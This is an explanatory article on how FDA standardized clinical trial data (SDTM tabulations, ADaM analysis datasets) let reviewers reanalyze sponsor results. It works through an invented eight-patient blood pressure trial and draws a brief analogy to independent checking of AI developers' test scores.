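# Standardized study data at the FDA: how common formats let a regulator reanalyze drug trials, and what AI testers would need to do the same

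## What a drug trial submission contains and why FDA reanalyzes it

A company that wants to sell a new drug in the United States must first convince the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the federal agency that regulates medicines, that the drug is safe and effective for its proposed use. Most of the evidence comes from clinical trials, experiments in which volunteers take the drug under a written plan. The company, not FDA, normally runs these trials or hires others to run them, then writes up the results and submits them. Regulators call a company, university or other institution in this role a sponsor.

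A drug sponsor stands to gain from the trial results it reports, so FDA asks for more than the report. Sponsors also submit patient-level data, the records for each person in the trial. FDA's reviewers use these for reanalysis, which means recomputing a result from the underlying records, by the original method or a different one. For studies that began after 17 December 2016, the data must generally arrive in common formats, so a reviewer who has learned the layout of one trial's data can find their way around the next. AI developers are in much the same position as drug sponsors, because they run many of the tests of their own models and publish the scores. An outsider who wants to recheck a score needs similar records.

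### How a sponsor plans and runs a trial

Trials of a drug usually move from smaller groups of people to larger ones as the sponsor learns about safety, dose, side effects and effectiveness. The sponsor plans how to analyze the results, as the US health department's inspector general noted in *How FDA Used Its Accelerated Approval Pathway Raised Concerns*. The main document is the protocol, which the sponsor writes before anyone enrolls. The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), through which regulators and drug companies agree on common rules, lists what a protocol should contain in its guideline on good clinical practice. FDA published the current version in September 2025. The guideline does not have the force of law in the United States, as Bieze pointed out in *FDA Publishes ICH E6(R3)* (2025), but it sets out what the agency expects.

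An invented trial, BP01, illustrates the vocabulary. A sponsor has a new pill for high blood pressure and recruits eight patients at two clinics. Each clinic is a site, and the doctor responsible for the trial there is the investigator. The trial has two arms: four patients take the drug, and four take a placebo, a pill that looks the same but has no active ingredient. A computer assigns patients to the arms by chance (randomization), so nobody can steer the healthier ones toward the drug. Neither the patients nor the clinic staff know who is taking which pill until the data are final (blinding).

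Staff measure each patient's systolic pressure, the higher of the two numbers in a blood pressure reading, at three visits: baseline (just before the first dose), week 4 and week 8. The primary endpoint, the main outcome used to judge whether the trial succeeds, is the change in systolic pressure from baseline to week 8. The sponsor will compare the average change in the drug and placebo arms. Staff also record adverse events, which are unwelcome medical events during the trial, whether or not the drug caused them. Eight patients are far too few to draw conclusions about a real drug, but the small number lets a reader check every figure by hand.

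The sponsor also decides in advance how it will calculate the result, either in the protocol or in a separate statistical analysis plan. ICH asks it to specify the statistical method, the threshold for success, which patients count and how it will handle missing values. The sponsor has to settle these early because someone who knows which patients took the drug could bias the result through even small choices. In BP01, leaving out one patient removes a quarter of an arm, and someone could easily find a plausible reason to leave out the one whose blood pressure rose.

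### From the clinic to the study report

At the week 8 visit, a nurse measures a patient's systolic pressure at 138 millimeters of mercury and writes the number in the patient's chart. The chart is a source record, which is where an observation is first recorded. Source records also include pharmacy and laboratory records, entries that patients make themselves and data from wearable sensors, according to the ICH definition reproduced in the glossary of the professional association ACRP. The investigator controls these records. ICH expects each entry to show who made it and corrections to leave the original entry visible.

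Site staff then copy the 138 into the case report form (CRF), now usually a screen in a system that the sponsor supplies. The form identifies the patient by a code that the site can trace to a name. Site and sponsor share control at this stage, and the ICH rules keep either from acting without the other's knowledge. The investigator is responsible for the accuracy of the entries. The sponsor should not change an entry without the investigator's prior agreement, and it should not have exclusive control of the captured data, because it could then make undetectable changes. The sponsor also appoints monitors, who do not treat patients at the site, to compare the forms with the charts, though they may check only a sample.

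The sponsor's data managers then arrange the form entries into tabulated data, which record what staff observed and follow a layout set by the SDTM standard. The reading of 138 gets its own row. From the tabulated data, the sponsor's statisticians derive analysis data, which follow a companion standard, ADaM, and can place the week 8 reading beside the same patient's baseline reading, the change between them and the treatment arm. Analysis data can also contain values that nobody observed. If a patient missed the week 8 visit, the analysis plan may call for estimating the missing reading, which statisticians call imputation.

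Programs turn the analysis data into tables and figures, which the sponsor puts into the clinical study report, a long document describing the trial's methods and results. There, the 138 appears only as part of an average. The sponsor may hire a contractor for any of this work, but under the ICH guideline the sponsor remains ultimately responsible for the reliability of the data.

So control of the data passes fairly early from the clinic to the sponsor, which has a stake in the outcome, and many of the judgments that can change the result come after that. Under ICH guidance, the sponsor should restrict editing before the final analysis and before it learns which participants took which treatment. Any later change to the data should be exceptional, authorized by the investigator and documented in the trial report. The source record stays at the clinic, where FDA inspectors can read it, but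 a reviewer starts from the tabulated data and cannot tell from those alone whether the nurse really saw 138.

### What arrives at FDA

Four kinds of application carry study data to FDA:

- Investigational new drug application (IND): a request to test an unapproved drug in people.
- New drug application (NDA): a request to market a new drug.
- Biologics license application (BLA): a request to market a biological product, such as a vaccine or an antibody.
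- Abbreviated new drug application (ANDA): a request to market a generic copy of an approved drug.

BP01 would form part of an NDA. The sponsor files it in the electronic Common Technical Document (eCTD), a standard arrangement of folders and documents in five modules. Module 4 is for animal and other nonclinical studies, and Module 5 is for clinical ones. Within Module 5 the study data have a folder tree of their own, which FDA's *Study Data Technical Conformance Guide* (2025) lays out level by level. For the invented trial it would look like this:

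| Item | What it holds for BP01 | Where it sits |
|---|---|---|
| Tabulated data | The recorded readings, visits and adverse events | m5/datasets/bp01/tabulations/sdtm |
| Analysis data | For each patient, the treatment arm, the baseline and week 8 readings and the change | m5/datasets/bp01/analysis/adam/datasets |
| Programs | The code behind the analysis data, tables and figures | m5/datasets/bp01/analysis/adam/programs |
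| Define files | Machine-readable descriptions of every dataset and variable | With the data they describe |
| Reviewer's guides | Plain explanations of anything unusual in the data | With the data, as csdrg.pdf (tabulated) and adrg.pdf (analysis) |
| Annotated CRF | The blank form, marked to show where each field ends up in the tabulated data | Module 5, as a PDF |
| Study report | The sponsor's account of methods and results | Module 5, outside the datasets folder |

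The fixed folder names let FDA's software find the datasets and prepare them for review with little manual work. Each dataset is in a file format called XPORT. The software company SAS Institute published the format openly, so a reviewer can convert the data for use in other programs.

FDA asks for the source code that produces all the analysis datasets and the tables and figures for the primary and secondary efficacy analyses. It asks for the code as plain text, along with the version of the software and the operating system. The code matters because a sentence in a report such as "missing values were imputed" fits many different calculations, and the code shows which one was used.

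FDA has since issued a newer edition, the *Study Data Technical Conformance Guide* (June 2026). Neither edition binds sponsors, who may take another approach if it satisfies the law. The duty to submit standardized data is binding, however, because it rests on a statute.

### Why the report is not enough

A reader may be unable to judge a trial's result even if every figure in the study report is correct. Suppose the report on BP01 gives a larger average fall in blood pressure on the drug than on placebo. With four patients in an arm, one patient with a very large fall could account for most of the difference, and the average alone would not reveal it. The report may well include a table that does, but the sponsor chose which tables to include.

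In some pivotal trials (the main ones behind an application) that met their primary endpoints, FDA's own analysis of the data exposed serious risks or flaws in method, according to a group of authors whose work was reported by the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society (RAPS). In one case that went before FDA's cancer drug advisers, the published results had not made clear a concern about deaths linked to treatment delays and adverse reactions. These examples were selected, so they don't show how often this happens. They also compare FDA's analysis with journal articles, which are much shorter than the study reports that sponsors send to the agency. Still, they suggest that a trial may need further review even if it meets its primary endpoint.

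In a review of 22 applications that FDA had at first turned down, which RAPS summarized, eight involved a disagreement between FDA and the sponsor over the primary endpoint. Patient-level data cannot settle that kind of dispute, because recomputing a change in blood pressure, for example, does not show whether blood pressure was the right thing to measure. Other applications failed partly because the applicant had accounted improperly for missing data or described the trial population poorly. Patient-level data can help in those cases, because a reviewer can redo the calculation another way and see whether the result changes.

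FDA's drug center has long treated reanalysis as a normal part of review. *Reviews Complete and Acceptable?*, a page from its handbook that dates from 2009 or earlier, describes much of primary review as an effort to "confirm and validate the sponsor's conclusion". The page's examples fall under three different checks, and a result can pass one and fail another.

The simplest check is to reproduce the sponsor's number. The reviewer uses the sponsor's analysis data and method to try to get the figure in the report, which for BP01 is the difference between the two arms' average changes. If the figures disagree, somebody has made an error or left out a step. Agreement shows little more than that the number follows from the data and the method. It would not reveal that the sponsor had wrongly excluded a patient, because the reviewer's calculation would leave out the same patient.

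Testing the number under other assumptions is meant to find that kind of problem. The reviewer asks the same question but changes the choices behind the answer. In the handbook's example, a reviewer disagrees with the sponsor about which patients are fit to evaluate and repeats the test on a different set. A reviewer can also change how missing data are handled. Suppose that one patient on the drug in BP01 had stopped coming after week 4. The sponsor could leave her out, use her week 4 reading in place of the missing one, or assume that her blood pressure returned to its starting level. These choices can produce three different results even when all the arithmetic is correct. Her absence hardly matters if the drug beats placebo under all three, but if it does so only under the sponsor's choice, the case for the drug depends on a guess about one patient.

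A reviewer can also ask questions that the sponsor did not. The handbook mentions effectiveness in a subpopulation that the sponsor never analyzed. In BP01, a reviewer might want to know whether the patients whose blood pressure fell furthest were the ones who complained of dizziness. The reviewer could not tell from a table of average changes and a table of adverse events, because only the individual patient records connect the two. Reviewers often have to return to the tabulated data for such questions, since the sponsor built the analysis data around its own. They also need the most restraint here, because anyone who tries enough subgroups will eventually find a striking one by luck, and with four patients in an arm almost any pattern could be an accident.

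## The tabulation standard: how SDTM stores what was observed

A reviewer who wants to answer a question the sponsor never asked has to go back to the tabulated data, which is only practical if the data look much the same from one trial to the next. The Clinical Data Interchange Standards Consortium (CDISC), a nonprofit, writes the common layout, the Study Data Tabulation Model (SDTM). The first version, CDISC's *Study Data Tabulation Model* (2004), came out within weeks of a companion for human trials, CDISC's *Study Data Tabulation Model Implementation Guide* (2004). Both have been revised many times, but the basic design has lasted.

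### One row for each observation

In SDTM each measurement gets its own row, so BP01's eight patients and three visits make 24 rows of systolic pressure. Someone recording the same trial in a spreadsheet would probably use one row per patient and one column per visit. The SDTM layout is tedious to read but easy to program with, because an extra visit adds rows without changing the columns. The same code can read a trial with three visits or thirty.

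Sponsors group related observations into domains, each with a two-letter code and normally its own dataset. Most domains belong to one of three classes, according to CDISC text reproduced by World Of Taxonomy. Interventions are things a patient takes, including the trial drug, other medicines, and alcohol or tobacco. Events are occurrences that nobody planned to measure, such as an adverse event or an illness before the trial. Findings are the results of planned evaluations, such as a laboratory test or one question on a questionnaire. A patient's complaint of dizziness is an event, while a blood pressure reading is a finding. The class largely determines a dataset's columns. Findings datasets have columns for the test, result and unit, while events datasets have columns for a description and the start and end dates.

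| Domain | Class | What one row holds in BP01 |
|---|---|---|
| DM (demographics) | Special purpose | One patient, with age, sex, site and treatment arm |
| EX (exposure) | Interventions | A period on one dose of the drug or placebo |
| AE (adverse events) | Events | One adverse event, such as a spell of dizziness |
| DS (disposition) | Events | A milestone or an exit, such as finishing the trial or dropping out |
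| VS (vital signs) | Findings | One measurement at one visit |
| LB (laboratory) | Findings | One laboratory result, such as blood glucose |

The treatment arm appears in DM and not in VS or AE. SDTM keeps such facts in one place, and FDA points out that the AE dataset has no room for a patient's arm, sex, age or race. Anyone who wants to compare dizziness on the drug with dizziness on placebo must first join AE to DM. (The analysis data repeat the arm wherever a calculation needs it.)

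The trial design datasets describe the study plan and contain no patient data. One lists the arms and the sequence of treatments in each, another the scheduled visits, and another the criteria for entering the trial. A trial summary dataset (TS) holds facts about the whole study, such as its start date, which FDA defines as the earliest date any enrolled patient gave informed consent. Because the plan is in the same form as the data, a program can compare the two and find, for example, every patient who missed a scheduled visit. Departures from the protocol have their own domain, DV, which FDA uses to help choose which clinics to inspect.

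### What the variable names mean

SDTM variable names look cryptic partly because FDA's file format limits them to eight characters, but they follow a pattern. VSORRES is the original result in the vital signs data and LBORRES is its equivalent in the laboratory data, so a reviewer who has learned one can guess the other. CDISC writes the shared part as --ORRES, with two hyphens standing for the domain code. FDA has been testing a newer format, Dataset-JSON, as a possible replacement for the current one, but the *CBER-CDER Data Standards Program Action Plan* (FDA, 2026) still listed it under development and testing in June.

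Each variable also has a role. Identifiers specify the study, patient and row. The topic variable names the thing observed, such as systolic pressure. Timing variables give the visit or date, and qualifiers hold everything else, including the result, its unit and whether the patient was sitting or standing.

CDISC once divided qualifiers into several subtypes. In slides from a US conference, CDISC (2022) conceded that people had assigned the subtypes inconsistently and made little use of them, and proposed dropping them. Sponsors don't submit the roles, so the change would hardly affect a dataset. The change is part of version 4.0 of the implementation guide, which CDISC opened for public review in February 2026. In *SDTM IG 4.0 and SDTM 3.0* (2026), Cytel expected the final text later in the year.

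### Identifiers, and what one zero can do

SDTM has two patient identifiers. SUBJID identifies a person's participation in one study, and USUBJID identifies the person across every study in the application. The BP01 patient who stopped coming after week 4 is the third patient at the first clinic, so her SUBJID might be 103 and her USUBJID BP01-103. If she later joins a follow-up trial, BP02, she may get a new SUBJID, but her USUBJID stays BP01-103 in the BP02 datasets. A reviewer can then match her records from the two trials.

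A person who fails screening and tries again keeps the same USUBJID but gets a new SUBJID for each attempt. Kelly (2026), in *SDTMIG v4.0*, gives sample data for a person who failed twice and then enrolled, with the SUBJIDs 1004, 1004B and 1004C. Without the shared USUBJID, a program would count this person as three people.

All of this depends on exact matching. Suppose patient 103 reported dizziness in March, and the AE dataset gives her identifier as BP01-0103 while every other dataset has BP01-103. A human reader would see the same patient, but a computer compares the text character by character and finds two. When the reviewer's program joins AE to DM to look up the treatment arm, the dizziness row matches no row in DM. Many ordinary joins drop such a row without raising an error, so the program produces a normal-looking table that shows no dizziness among the four patients on the drug,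 when one of them had it.

FDA has received applications with this fault, in which identifiers seemed to match across datasets but some had extra zeros at the front or elsewhere. It also warns sponsors against stray spaces, which are even harder to spot. FDA calls faulty USUBJIDs a common error, and sponsors often have to resubmit their data because of them. Its guide doesn't include a count, so "common" is the agency's impression rather than a measured rate.

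### The example patient's rows

Patient 103 had a systolic pressure of 150 at baseline and 134 at week 4, and did not come at week 8. In the VS dataset she has three rows, shown here with the most useful columns:

| USUBJID | VSSEQ | VSTESTCD | VSORRES | VSORRESU | VSSTRESN | VSSTRESU | VSSTAT | VISIT | VSDTC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BP01-103 | 1 | SYSBP | 150 | mmHg | 150 | mmHg | | BASELINE | 2025-03-03 |
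| BP01-103 | 2 | SYSBP | 134 | mmHg | 134 | mmHg | | WEEK 4 | 2025-03-31 |
| BP01-103 | 3 | SYSBP | | | | | NOT DONE | WEEK 8 | |

VSSEQ numbers her rows so another dataset can refer to one of them. VSTESTCD names the test, VSORRES and VSORRESU hold the result and unit as the clinic recorded them, and VSSTRESN and VSSTRESU hold the same result as a number in a standard unit. VSDTC is the date of measurement. A real dataset has more columns. *vs*, the documentation for a vital signs dataset from a CDISC pilot project, lists 24, including the patient's position and the place on the body where staff took the measurement.

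The third row has no number, not even an estimate, because estimates belong in the analysis data. In the tabulated data, the sponsor records only that the measurement was not taken, and can add the reason in another column, VSREASND. If the row were absent, a reviewer could not tell whether the patient had missed the visit, the nurse had forgotten to take the measurement, or someone had lost the reading before it reached the FDA.

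Not every sponsor's VS dataset will contain such a row. HL7, which writes standards for exchanging health records, lists VSSTAT as "permissible", CDISC's term for a variable that a sponsor may leave out. The help pages of Fountayn, a trial software vendor, show a mapping that automatically writes NOT DONE when a result is empty, but another system could produce no row.

As a safeguard, FDA wants every scheduled visit listed in the subject visits domain, SV, whether or not the visit took place. In version 3.3 of CDISC's guide, SV had one record for each actual visit, and version 3.4 widened this to actual or planned visits, according to Pinnacle 21's *Exploring Changes in SDTMIG 3.4 ADaMIG 1.3*. Under the older rule, patient 103's missing week 8 could have gone unrecorded in both datasets.

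FDA is more exact about questionnaires, because a blank answer can be proper. For example, people who have never smoked may have to skip the next five questions. If the questionnaire's developer has a rule for scoring skipped items, the sponsor should follow it. Otherwise the sponsor keeps a row for each skipped item, marks it NOT DONE, flags it as a conditional skip and leaves the result blank. A reviewer can then distinguish questions that didn't apply from those a patient refused to answer.

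### Units and dates

SDTM has both original and standardized columns because clinics can report the same measurement in different units. This doesn't happen with blood pressure, which clinics everywhere measure in millimeters of mercury, but it does with laboratory results. Suppose one BP01 clinic reports a blood glucose of 99 milligrams per deciliter and the other reports 5.5 millimoles per liter. These are the same concentration, but a program that averaged the two raw numbers would get a meaningless 52.25. In the standardized column both values are 5.5. The original column still holds the 99, so a reviewer can check the conversion, and could also notice a wrong conversion factor because it would make a whole clinic's results look odd.

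SDTM also stores the standardized result as text, because laboratories do not always report a number. A result of "<5" goes into the text column unchanged, and the numeric column stays empty. The statistician chooses whether to treat it as 5, 0, or something in between.

Dates follow ISO 8601, an international standard that puts the year before the month and the month before the day. Americans read 03/04/2025 as 4 March and British readers take it as 3 April, but 2025-03-04 is unambiguous. The format also allows incomplete dates. If patient 103 remembers only that her dizziness began in March, the sponsor enters 2025-03 rather than inventing a day.

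FDA wants each date to be accompanied by a study day, counted from the start of treatment. Patient 103 took her first dose on 3 March, which is day 1, so her week 4 visit on 31 March falls on day 29. The nurse never wrote down 29. The tabulated data therefore include a few derived values along with the raw ones, such as the study day and the phase of the trial, which every sponsor derives in the same way.

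### Fixed vocabularies

A common layout is of little use if one sponsor writes SYSBP and another writes "Systolic BP (seated)" for the same measurement. CDISC therefore maintains controlled terminology, which is a set of lists of permitted words for things such as tests, units and sexes. The US National Cancer Institute (NCI) publishes the lists. In NCI's *Define-XML Terminology* (2020), entries pair a permitted value with a code and a written definition. Sponsors can extend some of the lists when a trial needs a missing term. FDA generally prefers words to numeric codes in the tabulated data, so that readers don't have to remember whether 1 means male or female.

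CDISC's list for race has five categories, mainly suited to the United States, and other countries' regulators divide people differently. Kelly explains that version 4.0 no longer ties the race variable to that list. Sponsors must instead use the categories that the receiving agency requires, and a new, separate variable holds the answer as the sponsor collected it.

Adverse events need a much larger vocabulary, because patients and doctors can describe the same thing in dozens of ways. Sponsors use MedDRA, the Medical Dictionary for Regulatory Activities, which arranges terms in five levels, from specific ones up to broad groups such as nervous system disorders. The doctor's own words go into the variable AETERM. A coder matches them to an entry at the most specific level, and the term one level up, called the preferred term, goes into AEDECOD. "Light-headed" and "giddy" both become "Dizziness",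 so a program can count them together.

Coding takes judgment. If a patient felt dizzy when she stood up, a coder would probably choose the preferred term "Dizziness postural", which is separate from "Dizziness". This is an expected complaint with a drug that lowers blood pressure, and a reviewer who counted only "Dizziness" would miss it. Reviewers can avoid this by searching for related terms together or by checking AETERM, which stores the original words.

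Other choices are harder to undo. CDISC's guide lets sponsors collapse several linked adverse event records into one, so a headache that went from mild to severe and back could become a single row. PHUSE, an association of people who work with health data, confirmed that the guide allows this in reply to a user's question in October 2024. FDA also wants to know which criterion made an event serious, such as hospitalization, but sponsors frequently omit this even when the case report form asked for it.

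### Data that do not fit

No standard has a column for everything. Suppose the BP01 clinics note the size of the inflatable cuff, because a cuff too small for the arm gives readings that are too high. VS has no variable for that, and the sponsor may not add one. In the versions now in use, it goes into a separate dataset of supplemental qualifiers, SUPPVS, like this:

| RDOMAIN | USUBJID | IDVAR | IDVARVAL | QNAM | QLABEL | QVAL |
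|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VS | BP01-103 | VSSEQ | 2 | VSCUFSZ | Cuff Size | LARGE |

The row adds one property, a large cuff, to the VS record for patient BP01-103 whose VSSEQ is 2. Each supplemental record must attach to at least one parent record and shares the parent's timing, according to NCI's *NSVs (Non-Standard Variables) as Supplemental Qualifiers* (2022). It cannot have its own date or unit.

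To use the cuff size, a reviewer has to turn these rows into columns, convert the 2 from text into a number and match it to the right line of VS. QVAL holds only text, so a numeric property needs another conversion. Each step is simple, but a reviewer could drop or mismatch a record at any of them without noticing. This risk is a good reason for FDA's advice that variables supporting key analyses should generally stay out of supplemental datasets. If BP01's primary analysis covered only readings with the correct cuff, the trial's main result would depend on these steps. A sponsor who sees no alternative to putting such a variable there should talk to FDA's reviewers first and explain the choice in the reviewer's guide.

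Version 4.0 replaces these datasets with a layout in which cuff size is a column and each parent record has one row. The extra columns are still in a separate file, but reviewers no longer have to rearrange it, and numeric values can be stored as numbers. One small drawback, Cytel notes, is that a single supplemental record will no longer be able to apply to a whole group of parent records.

When no standard domain fits a whole type of observation, the sponsor can create a custom domain on the same pattern. FDA wants sponsors to confirm this first, raise the matter before submission, and explain the result in the reviewer's guide. A custom domain is less convenient for reviewers because their existing programs weren't written for it, but its identifiers and timing variables are familiar.

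Domains can also start outside the standard and be added later. In some trials, independent experts review the records and decide whether, say, a patient really had a heart attack. FDA wrote in December 2025 that no standard existed for these decisions, and asked sponsors to label them so that reviewers could distinguish them from the data as first collected. Version 4.0 adds a domain for them, based on an earlier proposal from PHUSE. Each expert's judgment gets its own rows, and Kelly stresses that the experts' decision must not change the original adverse event or laboratory record. A reviewer who doubts the experts can still see what the clinic reported.

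### Where FDA departs from CDISC

FDA's instructions differ in several places from SDTM, which it did not write. One difference concerns people who never received treatment. Suppose a ninth volunteer came to a BP01 clinic, turned out to have normal blood pressure and went home. If the sponsor includes her in DM, FDA wants all the treatment arm fields left blank. CDISC's guide allowed a phrase such as "Screen Failure" in the arm field, so a program that sorted patients by arm would find three groups in a two-arm trial. For a patient who was assigned to the drug but never took it, FDA wants the planned arm filled in and the actual arm left blank. CDISC's newer practice is close to FDA's, at least for screen failures. In Kelly's sample data for version 4.0, the arm fields are empty and a separate variable records the reason.

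Laboratory units are another difference. LB's standardized columns can hold only one unit for each result, and FDA wants that to be the SI (international metric) unit. It also wants a second dataset, LC, that has the same structure but gives standardized results in conventional units, which most American doctors use. Patient 103's glucose would be 5.5 in LB and 99 in LC. Ideally, the laboratory supplies both figures so the sponsor doesn't have to convert them. LC began as a custom domain created to meet FDA's requirements. CDISC has considered adopting it at the agency's request, but the proposal was still awaiting approval from CDISC's leadership in March 2026.

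FDA and CDISC nearly agree on how to record people who take part in a study more than once. DM allows one row for each person. FDA asks sponsors to put the main enrollment there and any additional screenings or enrollments in a custom domain. CDISC's new domain, DC, contains every participation, including those of people who took part only once, and the sponsor then draws DM from it. Cytel reported that CDISC issued a draft article on why DC differs from FDA's description alongside the draft of version 4.0.

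CDISC classes each variable as required, expected or permissible. FDA asks for all three kinds, even permissible variables, if the sponsor collected them or used them in a derivation.

These gaps exist partly because FDA updates its conformance guide more often than CDISC updates its standards. FDA issued the first edition of its guide in January 2014 and roughly 30 more by the end of 2023, according to Cytel's *New FDA Data Submission Requirements and Substantial Changes* (2024). CDISC took about five years to go from version 3.4 of its implementation guide to the draft of 4.0. FDA's guide may therefore contain recommendations that CDISC's standards don't yet include, as Quick observed in *A Little Bit of This and That* (2025). Sponsors have to read both, and FDA expects them to follow its own guide where the two conflict.

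## The analysis standard: how ADaM prepares data for statistics

BP01's primary endpoint, the change in systolic pressure from baseline to week 8, is not in the tabulated data. A statistician working from SDTM alone would have to find each patient's baseline and week 8 rows in VS, subtract one reading from the other, look up the treatment arm in DM, and decide what to do about patient 103, who has no week 8 reading. Analyzing adverse events takes similar work because AE has no columns for arm, age or sex. These steps are simple, but a reviewer who handled any of them differently from the sponsor could get a different answer without knowing why.

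Under the Analysis Data Model (ADaM), CDISC's companion to SDTM, the sponsor prepares the data for statistical analysis once and submits the result as a second set of datasets. FDA expects sponsors to use these datasets for the study report and for the summaries that combine several trials of a drug.

### Principles and rules

CDISC released the current model document in 2009. Minjoe and Widel, who have both worked on CDISC's ADaM team for more than 15 years, write in *ADaM Fundamental Principles vs. Rules* (2025) that its five principles are the part sponsors may not break. Analysis datasets must be clear, traceable to their source data, usable in common software and accompanied by metadata (descriptions of the data). They must also be "analysis-ready", meaning a statistician can run the analysis with minimal further programming.

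Minjoe and Widel think a dataset is "analysis-ready" if the procedures that produce a table can start from it, even when the table needs several. A typical adverse event table needs one procedure to count patients by body system, another to count them by preferred term and a third to work out percentages. Some programmers take "analysis-ready" to mean that a single command should produce the finished table, which Minjoe and Widel consider too strict.

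Standard layouts and variable names make the five principles easier to meet, but they belong to a separate list of about 700 conformance rules, which a computer can check. A sponsor may break one of these rules for a good reason if it explains why in the reviewer's guide. For example, a patient's record might give a start date later than the end date, and the sponsor may have decided to leave the error in the data. But Minjoe and Widel would not call a dataset ADaM at all if nobody can work out how the sponsor derived its values, even if it passes every check. No program can detect that fault, so a person has to read the data and their documentation.

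### One row per patient

The sponsor normally begins with the subject-level analysis dataset, ADSL, which has exactly one row for each patient. The tutorial *Module 3* insists on this order because every other analysis dataset takes its facts about patients from ADSL. Two of BP01's eight rows might look like this, with most columns left out:

| USUBJID | AGE | SEX | TRT01P | TRT01A | ITTFL | SAFFL | PPROTFL |
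|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BP01-102 | 61 | M | Placebo | Placebo | Y | Y | Y |
| BP01-103 | 57 | F | Drug | Drug | Y | Y | N |

TRT01P is the planned treatment and TRT01A is the actual one. They differ if, say, a pharmacist hands someone the wrong bottle. FDA also wants ADSL to include baseline characteristics the protocol treats as important, such as a disease severity score or a measure of kidney function.

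The sponsor then copies the columns that an analysis needs, including arm, age and sex, from ADSL into the other analysis datasets. SDTM avoids this kind of repetition, but here it is deliberate. A stray zero in an identifier can still spoil the join between datasets, but that join now happens in the sponsor's program, which FDA can read.

The last three columns are population flags, which mark the patients who count in each analysis. A trial's analysis plan gives the exact definitions, but these are the usual ones:

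| Flag | Population | Who gets a Y | Arm in which the patient counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ITTFL | Intent-to-treat | Every randomized patient, treated or not | The assigned arm |
| SAFFL | Safety | Every patient who took at least one dose | The treatment actually taken |
| PPROTFL | Per-protocol | Patients who followed the protocol closely enough to meet the plan's criteria | Usually the assigned arm |

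The intent-to-treat population keeps the two groups as randomization formed them. If patients who feel worse on a drug tend to quit and the sponsor leaves them out, the drug will look better than it is. The safety population leaves out people who never took the drug, because they cannot have had side effects from it and including many of them would make the drug look safer. A per-protocol analysis is meant to show how well the drug works in people who take it as planned, but those people may differ from the rest in ways that affect the result.

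Suppose BP01's plan requires a week 8 reading for the per-protocol population. Patient 103 then has an N in PPROTFL, so the per-protocol population has seven patients, while the other two populations have eight each. Some trials also define a full analysis set (FASFL), which is close to the intent-to-treat population but allows a few exclusions, such as patients who never took a dose.

These flags must be Y or N, never blank, as SAS's *Validation Checks* specify. A blank could mean that the patient had been excluded or that nobody had decided yet. A flag does not give the reason for a decision, so a reviewer who doubts an N in PPROTFL has to check it against the plan's criteria and the protocol deviations in the tabulated data.

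### Measurements and the missing week 8

Measurements go into a layout called the Basic Data Structure (BDS). It has one or more records per subject, per analysis parameter and, where the analysis needs one, per timepoint, according to CDISC's guide, which Minjoe quotes in an earlier paper. The parameter (PARAM) is what was measured, with its unit, and AVISIT is the visit to which the analysis assigns the value. AVAL is the value itself, BASE is the patient's baseline value and CHG is AVAL minus BASE. The sponsor repeats the baseline on every later row, so anyone can check CHG using that row alone.

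BP01's vital signs dataset in this layout is ADVS, and patient 103 has three rows for systolic pressure:

| AVISIT | VISIT | ADY | AVAL | BASE | CHG | ABLFL | DTYPE | VSSEQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | BASELINE | 1 | 150 | 150 | | Y | | 1 |
| Week 4 | WEEK 4 | 29 | 134 | 150 | -16 | | | 2 |
| Week 8 | WEEK 4 | 29 | 134 | 150 | -16 | | LOCF | 2 |

In the tabulated data, her week 8 row has no reading and the status NOT DONE. In the analysis data, she has a week 8 value of 134, because BP01's analysis plan calls for last observation carried forward (LOCF), a method that fills a gap with the patient's previous reading. The row shows where the number came from. VISIT still reads WEEK 4, the study day (ADY) is still 29, and the sequence number, 2, identifies the week 4 row in VS.

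ABLFL marks the row that supplies the baseline. This is simple in BP01, but some plans define the baseline as the average of several readings. If a patient had readings of 144 and 145 before treatment, the sponsor would add a row with an AVAL of 144.5, enter AVERAGE in the derivation type column (DTYPE) and put the baseline flag there. The sponsor would then calculate every change for that patient from this average, which is not a recorded reading.

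AVISIT and VISIT can also differ when nothing is missing. A patient might come in a week late for the week 8 visit, and under the plan, any reading within ten days of the target might count as week 8. VISIT keeps the clinic's name for the visit, and AVISIT records the week the statistician assigns to the reading.

Laboratory results need two BDS datasets, ADLB in SI units and ADLC in conventional units, for the same reason that FDA wants both LB and LC. FDA also asks sponsors to include results from unscheduled visits and local laboratories.

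### Keeping imputed rows separate

DTYPE is blank on rows with an ordinary observed value, so a reviewer can get the data as observed by selecting only those rows. Selecting the rows where DTYPE is blank or LOCF gives the data for the sponsor's analysis. Adding imputed rows is routine enough that Gayatri wrote an open-source function in the programming language R to create them and fill in DTYPE.

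The entries in DTYPE come from controlled terminology. CDISC's *ADaM Terminology* (2019) lists 22 methods, and sponsors may add others. Reviewers need to read the codes carefully, because statisticians often use BOCF for "baseline observation carried forward", but in CDISC's list it means *best* observation carried forward, and the baseline method is BLOCF. For patient 103, carrying forward the best observation (134, from week 4) gives a change of -16, while carrying forward her baseline gives 0.

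A program that ignores the flag can produce a wrong result. Suppose BP01's plan also included a second analysis that carried the baseline forward. Patient 103 would then have two week 8 rows, one with a change of -16 and one with a change of 0. A program that selected the week 8 rows and ignored DTYPE would average five changes for the four patients on the drug. The result, -8.8, would be wrong for both analyses, and the program would give no error message.

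CDISC considered a layout that would have prevented this mistake. Each method would have had its own complete set of rows and its own visit names, such as "Week 4 (LOCF)", so that choosing a visit would also choose the method. CDISC rejected it mainly because it would have duplicated so many rows. Sponsors can reduce the risk by adding another flag, such as ANL01FL, to the rows that belong in a particular analysis.

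### The sponsor's result

For the primary analysis the sponsor uses the intent-to-treat population and the week 8 rows, including the imputed one:

| Patient | Arm | BASE | AVAL at week 8 | CHG | DTYPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BP01-101 | Drug | 148 | 138 | -10 | |
| BP01-103 | Drug | 150 | 134 | -16 | LOCF |
| BP01-202 | Drug | 156 | 144 | -12 | |
| BP01-204 | Drug | 146 | 140 | -6 | |
| BP01-102 | Placebo | 152 | 149 | -3 | |
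| BP01-104 | Placebo | 147 | 142 | -5 | |
| BP01-201 | Placebo | 155 | 155 | 0 | |
| BP01-203 | Placebo | 149 | 145 | -4 | |

The changes on the drug add up to -44, an average of -11. Those on placebo add up to -12, an average of -3. The sponsor therefore reports a difference of -8, meaning systolic pressure fell 8 millimeters of mercury more on the drug than on placebo. In a real trial, the sponsor would also report the uncertainty around this figure and would probably adjust for differences in baseline pressure.

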